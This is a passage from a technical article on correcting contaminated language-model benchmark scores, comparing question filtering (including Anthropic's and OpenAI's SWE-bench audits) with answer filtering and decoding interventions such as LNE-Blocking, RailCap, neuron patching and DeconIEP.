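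Even a perfect detector might not recover the clean score, because training on leaked questions can also raise C, the contaminated model's accuracy on unleaked questions. For Chai and colleagues' contaminated Mistral, dropping every leaked question would still leave the score about 59 points too high on TruthfulQA, but only 7 points too high on MMLU.

### Which questions get dropped

The formula also assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to difficulty, which is probably wrong. Min-k% Prob flags text without surprising words, and many textbook questions have none, whether or not they leaked. CDD's false alarms are probably mostly easy questions. A search engine is most likely to find standard exercises and famous examples.

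Suppose none of a benchmark's 100 questions leaked. A model solves 95% of the 40 conventional questions and 40% of the other 60, for a score of 0.62. A detector wrongly flags 12 of the conventional questions and 3 of the others. The model scores 0.58 on the remaining 85, so the EPG is about 0.04 even though there was no leak. An evaluator could reduce this bias by comparing flagged and unflagged questions of similar difficulty. This would require a measure of difficulty that the leak had not affected, such as results from models older than the benchmark.

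The bias can also go the other way. If the flagged questions are unusually hard, dropping them raises the score of an honest model.

Filtering also makes models harder to compare, because a detector that examines a model's outputs or token probabilities will flag different questions for different models, leaving each with a different subset of the test. Developers have sometimes reported scores on different subsets for technical reasons. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks could score between 72% and 76% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. Dropping suspected leaks usually removes more questions than these technical exclusions do, and the choice of questions is less likely to be neutral.

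One approach is to drop every question that the detector flags for any model and score all the models on the rest. The comparison is then fair in the sense that every model is scored on the same questions, but the test shrinks as more models are added. If the detector flagged an independent random 10% of the questions for each of ten models, only about 35% would survive. In practice the flags overlap more than they would by chance, so the loss is smaller. The older models' scores still have to be recomputed whenever a new model causes more questions to be dropped.

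### What Anthropic and OpenAI do

Anthropic used this solution in April 2026 in the system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix a real problem in an open-source project and a set of tests checks its code change, or patch.

A Claude model, acting as the auditor, compared each patch with the project's own fix and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorised that fix. Copied code counted as evidence if there were other reasonable ways to write it, and so did distinctive comments that matched the original. Anthropic instructed the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged long verbatim matches in the comments. If either check flagged even one attempt by any model,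 Anthropic treated the problem as potentially memorised and removed it for all the models.

Anthropic then rescored the models at every possible cut-off for the auditor's probability instead of choosing one. At 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Subtracting those 3.5 points from each of the original leads gives the smallest lead that could remain:

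| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead in points | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The lead held at the other cut-offs too, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement and adds that the model made similar gains on private benchmarks.

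Trying every cut-off is good practice because readers don't have to trust one arbitrary choice. But all the cut-offs use the same auditor, which looks for copied text. Like peakedness, the auditor can miss cases where a model remembers the idea behind a fix but writes its own code, because it may give these cases a low probability whatever the cut-off.

The flagged problems were also harder than average for the older models, whose pass rates fell when Anthropic put those problems back. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly level. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some hard problems that the older models could not solve. As a stronger model, it may instead have solved them without having memorised them and written code much like the original. The screen cannot distinguish between these explanations, but removing the problems keeps any memorised answers to them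 out of the comparison.

OpenAI had already stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified two months earlier, without publishing a rescored result or an estimate of how many tasks had leaked. Its investigation tested whether models had memorised anything about the tasks. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to elicit details from three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. Where the evidence looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its prompts. In one case, Gemini reproduced a task's description and its fix from little more than the task's ID number.

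A leak can also help a model that doesn't know the fix itself. The hidden tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared around Django 4.1. A patch written with that knowledge may not resemble the original, so a text comparison could easily miss it. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) had looked for such background knowledge by showing models only the problem description and asking which file needed changing. It found evidence that memorisation might account for part of the progress on SWE-bench Verified.

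OpenAI's audit also makes very high scores on the benchmark hard to interpret. It examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved reliably, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of their tests reject correct solutions or check for things the description never mentions. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview, at 93.9%, must have passed more than 50 of them. It may have memorised details of the real projects or inferred the missing requirements from the surrounding code. Anthropic's filter could have removed some of these tasks, but the system card does not list the tasks that were removed.

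SWE-bench Verified has since disappeared from Anthropic's results as well. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still includes it, but the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports only the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions. Neither card's table of contents has a section on contamination like the one in April. The September card does include DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its developers wrote from scratch to avoid leaks. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on 49 mathematics problems taken from research papers of June 2026, the last month covered by the model's training data. Anthropic says it did not check whether those papers were in the training data.

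### Dropping questions compared with filtering answers

The practical choice of method depends partly on what the evaluator can see. Searching for overlaps requires the training data, and Min-k% Prob requires token probabilities. TED needs only text, but it needs 51 answers per question. Anthropic's auditor also works from text and can judge a single attempt, though it needs the original fix for comparison. Judging single attempts avoids many runs when testing coding agents, since five attempts at each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks make 2,500 runs, while TED would need 25,500. TED would probably also remove very few answers, because two long patches are rarely within two token edits of each other.

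Removing a suspected question discards all of a model's answers to it, including any sign that the model could have solved the problem without help. TED removes only the suspected answers and keeps the question, which preserves the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty as long as some answers remain. But two models can then have very different numbers of answers left on the same question, so their scores are less comparable than the shared list of questions makes them appear. With question removal, anyone can see how many questions are gone, and if the evaluator publishes the list, others can score their own models on the same subset.

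If little of the benchmark has leaked and the detector is reasonably accurate, dropping suspected questions is probably the safer choice. It leaves most of the benchmark untouched, whereas TED can lower the score on any question that a model answers consistently. If the detector is poor, the number of dropped questions and a stable score across cut-offs offer little reassurance.

When nearly all the questions have leaked, removing the suspected ones leaves few to score. If 90% of HumanEval had leaked, the detector in the example above would leave about 35 of the 164 problems, and about 21 of those would be leaked problems it had missed. TED keeps all 164 problems, but if the model repeats memorised answers nearly every time, TED leaves few or no samples to score, as happened when it cut Llama 3.1's GSM8K score to 0.05.

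Anthropic faced this situation with two benchmarks of questions about images. For CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers, it found that most of the question-and-answer pairs were in its training data. It altered 100 questions or images to change the correct answers, instead of scoring the remainder. For example, it asked for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview and two competing models all scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals, so they probably did not benefit much from memorised answers, unless the altered versions were easier. For MMMU-Pro, which draws on university exams and textbooks, a large fraction of the images had leaked and few of the questions were easy to alter, so Anthropic left that benchmark out of the system card.

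## Changing how answers are generated

When a model repeats a memorised answer almost every time, TED leaves few answers to score, and dropping the question leaves none. A third option is to change how the model generates its answer so that it has to produce a different one. This gives every question a score, but it can also spoil answers the model would have got right without a leak. Most of these methods also need more access to the model than TED does.

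### LNE-Blocking

In *LNE-Blocking*, Hou and colleagues forbid the model's favourite tokens at the start of its answer. LNE stands for length-normalised entropy, the average entropy per token of the greedy answer. It is low when the model is nearly certain of every next token, which they treat as a sign of memorisation. The evaluator needs the model's token probabilities and control over decoding, but no reference model. For each question, the method has four steps:

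1. Generate the greedy answer and compute LNE = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(j) log pᵢ(j), where N is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at step i.
2. Compute the number of steps to block, round((1 − LNE/2) × L). L is the largest number allowed for the task, 4 for HumanEval and 7 for GSM8K.
3. Start the answer again. At each blocked step, forbid the most probable token and take the runner-up.
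4. Finish the answer with ordinary greedy decoding and mark it.

The formula divides LNE by 2 because LNE mostly fell between 0 and 2 in the models tested. On HumanEval, an LNE of 0.1 gives 0.95 × 4 = 3.8, which rounds up to four, so the method blocks four steps. With an LNE of 1.2, it blocks two.

The number of blocked steps may depend less on memorisation than the formula suggests. The branching factors that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 models correspond to an entropy of 0.2 to 0.3 per token. On GSM8K, a clean model with that entropy would have six steps blocked, one fewer than a model reciting with complete certainty. Hou and colleagues also tried blocking a fixed number of steps for CodeLlama on HumanEval. With three steps blocked, the score differed from the clean score by 0.041 on average, compared with 0.037 for the full method.

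The next table gives scores from greedy decoding, so the clean scores differ from those in the tests of TED. The last three columns show the scores before and after blocking at the same stages of contamination.

| Benchmark and model | Clean score | Clean model after blocking | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 0.165 | 0.073 | 0.317 → 0.094 | 0.819 → 0.113 | 0.913 → 0.117 |
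| HumanEval, Llama 2 | 0.128 | 0.098 | 0.289 → 0.144 | 0.742 → 0.134 | 0.861 → 0.128 |
| HumanEval, CodeLlama | 0.311 | 0.268 | 0.447 → 0.307 | 0.784 → 0.282 | 0.870 → 0.271 |
| HumanEval, Llama 3.1 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.524 → 0.356 | 0.893 → 0.364 | 0.936 → 0.305 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.252 → 0.163 | 0.637 → 0.224 | 0.853 → 0.222 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 0.555 | 0.475 | 0.592 → 0.429 | 0.889 → 0.487 | 0.993 → 0.488 |

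Blocking is much steadier than TED. Under heavy contamination, its scores stay within 0.08 of the clean scores, whereas TED's score was 0.67 too low for Llama 3.1 on GSM8K. Blocking also keeps Llama 3.1 above Llama 2 on that benchmark, while TED reversed their order.

Blocking lowers clean models' scores more than TED does. It reduces the clean CodeGen's score by 0.092 on HumanEval and the clean Llama 3.1's by 0.080 on GSM8K, while TED never lowered a clean model's score by more than 0.023 in the same study. When contamination is light, this loss can outweigh the benefit of blocking. Mildly contaminated Llama 3.1 scores only 0.037 too high on GSM8K before blocking, but 0.126 too low after it.

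The printed answers show how blocking works and how it goes wrong. For a function that lists the numbers from 0 to n, the model switched from a one-line solution to a correct loop. For a function that finds how deeply parentheses are nested, it switched from the correct solution to one that only counts opening parentheses. Hou and colleagues take the second case as evidence of the model's real ability, but a model that could solve the problem might also fail after four forced substitutions. Some substitutions are odd. Blocking the token for `return` once made the model write `# TODO` and then a correct one-line solution. Another time, the model chose a version of the token without the leading space, which became part of a variable called `returnnumber`.

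Forced substitutions can also break the code. Of the programs that the clean Llama 3.1 wrote without blocking, 8.5% had syntax or indentation errors. With blocking, the share was 7.2% under mild contamination but 39.6% under heavy contamination. Hou and colleagues describe the effect on coherence as minimal, which is hard to accept when about 40% of the heavily contaminated model's programs cannot run. To score 0.305 despite these errors, that model must solve about half of the problems for which its code runs, compared with 38% for the clean model. Broken code therefore lowers the average score and hides some of the remaining inflation, which makes the correction look better than it is. This fits the method's poor result on SA-PPG, which compares solve probabilities question by question.

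### The Phi-1 case

Hou and colleagues also applied LNE-Blocking to Phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters that Microsoft released in 2023. It was trained on selected web pages and on textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. There was no known leak of test data into its training set, but blocking lowered its HumanEval score from 0.524 to 0.274. Hou and colleagues suggest that Phi-1 may have overfitted to its training data.

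That is possible, since synthetic exercises can closely resemble test questions, but the drop is weak evidence for it. Blocking removed 48% of Phi-1's score and 56% of CodeGen's, even though Hou and colleagues assume that CodeGen is clean. A small model that has learned one narrow style of code may simply recover badly from an unusual opening.

Their further tests support this second explanation. They deliberately contaminated Phi-1 with HumanEval, and its score after blocking fell to 0.226, 0.169 and 0.124 as contamination increased. If 0.274 were Phi-1's real ability, blocking should have produced roughly that score each time. The extra training may also have damaged the model, because its score without blocking dropped to 0.421 in the mild stage.

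### RailCap

LNE-Blocking decides how much to interfere before the second answer begins. RailCap, which Hou and colleagues introduced in August 2026 in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, decides at every token. The name comes from the idea that a contaminated model runs along its greedy answer as if on rails. RailCap also needs token scores and control over decoding but no reference model, and it works as follows:

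1. Generate the greedy answer. Store every run of four consecutive tokens in it, together with the token that comes next.
2. Sample a new answer token by token. Before each token, check whether the last four tokens match a stored run.
3. If they match, lower the score of the token that followed that run in the greedy answer until it is no higher than the runner-up's. If they do not match, change nothing.
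4. Draw the next token at temperature 0.7 and continue. Repeat for 50 samples.

Suppose the model gives the greedy next token a probability of 96%, the runner-up 2% and two others 1% each. Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.7 picks the greedy token 99% of the time. With the cap, it picks the greedy token and the runner-up 36% of the time each, and the other two 14% each. A capped token cannot have a probability above one half because the runner-up is at least as likely. The chance of following the greedy answer through ten capped steps is therefore at most 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

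The four tokens can match anywhere in the greedy answer, so RailCap can detect a recitation that resumes after an inserted comment or a renamed variable. TED's edit threshold would miss such a recitation.

A cap does less harm than a ban because the greedy token is often correct whether or not the model memorised it. After "6 × 3 =", a ban rules out the correct token, "18", while a cap keeps it among the most likely choices. A cap can still create a substantial chance of error at a step the model would otherwise get right, but other greedy tokens, such as connecting words, have harmless alternatives.

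Hou and colleagues compared capping and banning on Llama 2 and GSM8K by splitting SA-PPG into scores that were too high and scores that were too low. Capping gave 0.094 for scores that were too high and 0.097 for scores that were too low, a total of 0.191. Banning gave 0.073 and 0.146, a total of 0.219, so it removed slightly more inflation but pushed scores too low by much more. Matching only one token instead of four gave the highest figure for scores that were too low, 0.222. Matching anywhere from three to seven tokens worked about equally well.

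RailCap had the lowest SA-PPG, and so the smallest error, in all six settings:

| Leaked wording | Model | No intervention | Shortcut neuron patching | RailCap | Error removed by RailCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2 | 0.326 | 0.248 | 0.191 | 41% |
| Original | Gemma | 0.315 | 0.240 | 0.231 | 27% |
| Original | Pythia | 0.213 | 0.203 | 0.165 | 23% |
| Reworded | Llama 2 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 18% |
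| Reworded | Gemma | 0.221 | 0.212 | 0.170 | 23% |
| Reworded | Pythia | 0.191 | 0.171 | 0.143 | 25% |

The improvement is consistent, but most of the error remains in every setting. The average looks better. With the original wording, RailCap lowered Llama 2's average from about 0.54 to 0.30, compared with a clean score of 0.22.

All six settings use GSM8K, so it is unclear how well RailCap would work on short programs, where a few forced changes matter more. Hou and colleagues also do not report how RailCap affects the clean model. Any model will often repeat four tokens of its own greedy answer, especially in stock phrases, so RailCap must also interfere with answers that were not memorised.

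### Shortcut neuron patching

An evaluator who has the model's weights can change how it computes its answers. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (June 2025) is based on the hypothesis that contamination creates shortcuts in a small number of neurons. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values that a layer's feed-forward network computes for each token.

To find these neurons, the researchers fine-tune a base model twice, once with leaked questions and once without. They measure how much each neuron's activation differs between the two versions on the benchmark's questions. They then take groups of 512 neighbouring neurons and replace their activations with the base model's. Each group gets the score

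(drop in the contaminated model's accuracy) + 1 − (drop in the clean model's accuracy).

A group whose replacement lowers the contaminated model's result by 10 points and the clean model's by 2 points would score 1.08. They keep the 5,000 highest-ranked neurons, which is 1.4% of those in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. To evaluate another model built on the same base, they run both models on the text so far, copy the 5,000 activations from the base model into the other model, generate one token and repeat.

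On half of GSM8K's test questions, patching removed most of the gain in score that came from exposure. Llama 2 scored 80.0% after five exposures and 30.2% with patching, while a model fine-tuned only on general instructions scored 20.2%. The corresponding figures for Mistral are 88.7%, 45.6% and 42.5%. Patching changed the scores of the two models trained only on general instructions by about 1 point or less.

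But patching also lowered the score of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on GSM8K's public training questions, from 35.0% to 28.5%. The researchers consider this a success because they want to remove any advantage from knowing the benchmark's format, but someone who thinks training on public questions is legitimate would consider it damage. Because the replacement activations come from the base model, the method may remove useful skills as well as shortcuts learned in fine-tuning.

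They also tested 19 models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and compared the scores with the mathematics part of MixEval, a more recent benchmark. Patching lowered one model, llamaRAGdrama, from 45.2% to 21.7% on GSM8K, much closer to its 15.5% on MixEval. Based on the published scores, the rank correlation with MixEval is 0.92 before patching and 0.97 after. Without llamaRAGdrama, both correlations are 0.96, so patching corrected one suspicious model but did not otherwise improve the ranking.

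Finding the neurons took 78 hours on three A100 graphics processors for one 7-billion-parameter architecture. The evaluator has to repeat the search for each new architecture, because the important neurons differ.

### DeconIEP

Chai and colleagues change the model's input rather than its neurons. A language model first converts each token of a question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method, DeconIEP (Decontamination via Inference-time Embedding Perturbation), adds a small adjustment to these numbers without changing the text of the question.

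A separate four-layer network computes the adjustment δ(x) for each question x:

δ(x) = ζ · tanh(G(e(x))),

where e(x) is the question's embedding, G is the network and ζ is a limit, normally 0.001. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no number can change by more than ζ. Chai and colleagues train the network on 400 other questions from the benchmark. The training makes the contaminated model's output on the adjusted input resemble a reference model's output on the ordinary input. The reference is usually the base model from which the contaminated one was fine-tuned. It does not have to be completely clean, and results hardly changed when up to 30% of the benchmark had leaked into it.

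Chai and colleagues tested DeconIEP against shortcut neuron patching. The first four columns of figures in the table show scores on questions the model saw three times in training. The last two show how much each method changed the score when that benchmark had not leaked, so the best result is no change.

| Benchmark and model | Clean score | Raw score | Patching | DeconIEP | Change without a leak, patching | Change without a leak, DeconIEP |
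|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 0.287 | 0.976 | 0.668 | 0.533 | 0.129 | 0.019 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.555 | 0.976 | 0.684 | 0.620 | 0.207 | 0.009 |
| TruthfulQA, LLaMA-3 | 0.474 | 0.986 | 0.818 | 0.536 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 0.451 | 0.892 | 0.380 | 0.458 | 0.152 | 0.016 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 0.670 | 0.905 | 0.416 | 0.785 | 0.256 | 0.029 |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3 | 0.576 | 0.921 | 0.690 | 0.741 | 0.190 | 0.041 |

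DeconIEP comes closer to the clean score than patching in five of the six cases and does far less damage where nothing leaked. Patching does much worse here than in its developers' own tests, which may come from the multiple-choice format or from how Chai and colleagues located the neurons. For LLaMA-3 exposed to HumanEval five times, DeconIEP reduced the error from 0.36 to 0.08. It was less successful for Qwen2.5 exposed to TruthfulQA five times, leaving the score 0.235 too high.

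The limit ζ controls how strongly DeconIEP intervenes. For LLaMA-3 on TruthfulQA, raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 cut the error from 0.226 to 0.022, but the change on clean tests grew from 0.024 to 0.062. An evaluator who does not know the clean score cannot tell which setting is right, as with TED's threshold.

DeconIEP is trained to pull the model towards its base model. The clean model in these tests was that same base with some general fine-tuning, so the two probably have similar scores, and moving towards one also means moving towards the other. If legitimate training had made a model much better than its base, DeconIEP might remove some of that improvement too.

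### Rewording questions and using several models

Evaluators can also try to avoid recitation by changing the prompt. In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) flag suspicious questions with Min-k% Prob, have GPT-4 reword them, and repeat up to three times if the new version is still flagged. For mathematics problems, GPT-4 changes the story but keeps the numbers. The method lowered a contaminated Llama 2's score on leaked GSM8K questions from 40.1% to 30.9%, but the model scored only 18.6% on comparable unseen questions. On MMLU, its score fell from 87.5% to 70.9%, compared with 53.6% on unseen questions. Rewording therefore removed a little less than half of the gap between leaked and unseen questions. Other groups found smaller effects. In Chai and colleagues' tests, the method left Mistral's score on leaked TruthfulQA questions at 0.976. When Sun and colleagues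 compared 20 rewriting methods, 76.8% of GSM8K marks stayed the same after a mild leak with this method, barely more than the 74.8% with the original wording.

A newer approach compares several versions of the contaminated model to see where they disagree. Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, train five versions on the same data in different orders. They argue that the probability a model gives a memorised answer depends on when that answer appeared in training, so the versions will give it different probabilities. For an easy question, all five should give the answer a high probability.

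The first method, called debiasing, computes the standard deviation σ of the five probabilities for the correct option in each multiple-choice question. It then multiplies the tested model's probability for that option by 1 − 2σ and shares the remainder among the other options. With σ = 0.3, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and another option may now have the highest probability. The second method, unlearning, fine-tunes the model to reproduce the corrected probabilities.

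Sun, Zhan and Gales contaminated a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model by training it on half of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For that half, the target is the score of a model trained on the other half instead. For the half the contaminated model did not see, the target is its score before correction. The last column is the average of the two halves.

| Method | Leaked half | Unleaked half | Whole benchmark |
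|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 43.4% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| No correction | 60.6% | 42.2% | 51.4% |
| Rewording and shuffling the options | 51.8% | 41.5% | 46.7% |
| DeconIEP | 42.7% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Debiasing | 43.7% | 30.0% | 36.9% |
| Unlearning | 52.1% | 33.3% | 42.7% |

Debiasing and DeconIEP are almost exactly right on the leaked half but lose 10 to 12 points on the unleaked half. Debiasing can only lower the probability of the correct option, so it penalises every unleaked question on which the five versions disagree. Unlearning has a nearly perfect overall average only because a score that is 9 points too high offsets one that is 9 points too low. Rewording and shuffling, the simplest method in the table, gives a better overall average than either debiasing or DeconIEP.

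Disagreement between versions is still a promising signal. Among answers that the contaminated model gave with a probability above one half, disagreement had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the correction each question actually needed, while the correlation for the model's own confidence was just over 0.4. But developers rarely release five separately trained versions of a model, and outsiders cannot recreate them without the training data.

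### Access, cost and failures compared

The cost column leaves out the work of choosing settings such as τ, L and ζ.

| Method | Access needed | Reference model | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED | Text of the answers | None | 51 answers per question | Few or no answers left after heavy contamination |
| LNE-Blocking | Token probabilities, control of decoding | None | 2 answers per question | Broken answers, lower scores for clean models |
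| RailCap | Token scores, control of decoding | None | 51 answers per question | Much of the error on single questions remains |
| Shortcut neuron patching | Weights and activations | Base model, plus one clean and one contaminated version for the search | 78 hours on three processors per architecture, then two models at every token | Large losses on some clean tests |
| DeconIEP | Weights and input embeddings | Base model or earlier version | Training a small network on about 400 benchmark questions | Lower scores on unleaked questions |
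| Question rewriting | Token probabilities to find suspicious questions | None | Up to three rewrites per flagged question | The memorised advantage survives the new wording |
| Uncertainty-based debiasing | Option probabilities and the answer key | No clean model, but five contaminated versions | Five training runs | Lower scores on unleaked questions |

For a closed model that returns only text, the only methods in the table that work without changes are TED and rewriting every question instead of only the suspicious ones. With an open model, LNE-Blocking needs by far the least compute, and RailCap has the best question-by-question results. DeconIEP looks better than patching in Chai and colleagues' tests, but the losses that Sun, Zhan and Gales found make its advantage on clean questions uncertain.

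### Whether the score still describes the model

People who use a model get its ordinary output, not output produced with its first seven tokens forbidden or with 5,000 activations copied from another model. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a benchmark score as a joint property of at least five things: the system, the software that runs the test, the effort allowed for getting answers, the questions sampled and the contamination status. Altered decoding changes how the test runs in order to cancel the effect of contamination, so the score reflects both the model and the intervention.

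Such a score can still be useful if it predicts how the unaltered model would do on new questions of the same kind. An evaluator can check this by comparing the altered model's score on new questions with the score from ordinary decoding. LNE-Blocking does poorly on the closest available check, because it lowers clean models' scores by up to 0.09.

Blocking may work better as a common test condition. With blocking, the heavily contaminated CodeLlama scores 0.271 on HumanEval and the clean version scores 0.268. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the scores are 0.488 and 0.475. The contaminated version loses nearly all its advantage in both cases, although the contaminated Llama 2 still leads its clean version by 0.089 on GSM8K. Comparing different models is harder, because blocking lowers the clean CodeGen's HumanEval score by 56% and the clean CodeLlama's by only 14%. A difference between two models'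 blocked scores may therefore reflect how well each model handles interruptions.

Patching and DeconIEP both make a model behave more like its base, so two models fine-tuned from the same base may look more alike than they are. By contrast, TED scores answers that a user could have received, although it leaves out the most common ones.

None of these experiments used a reasoning model, whose responses can be thousands of tokens long. Blocking the first seven tokens of such a response would probably change little beyond its opening phrase. RailCap would have thousands of stored runs to match, many of them ordinary phrases, and could constantly interfere with reasoning that the model had never memorised.
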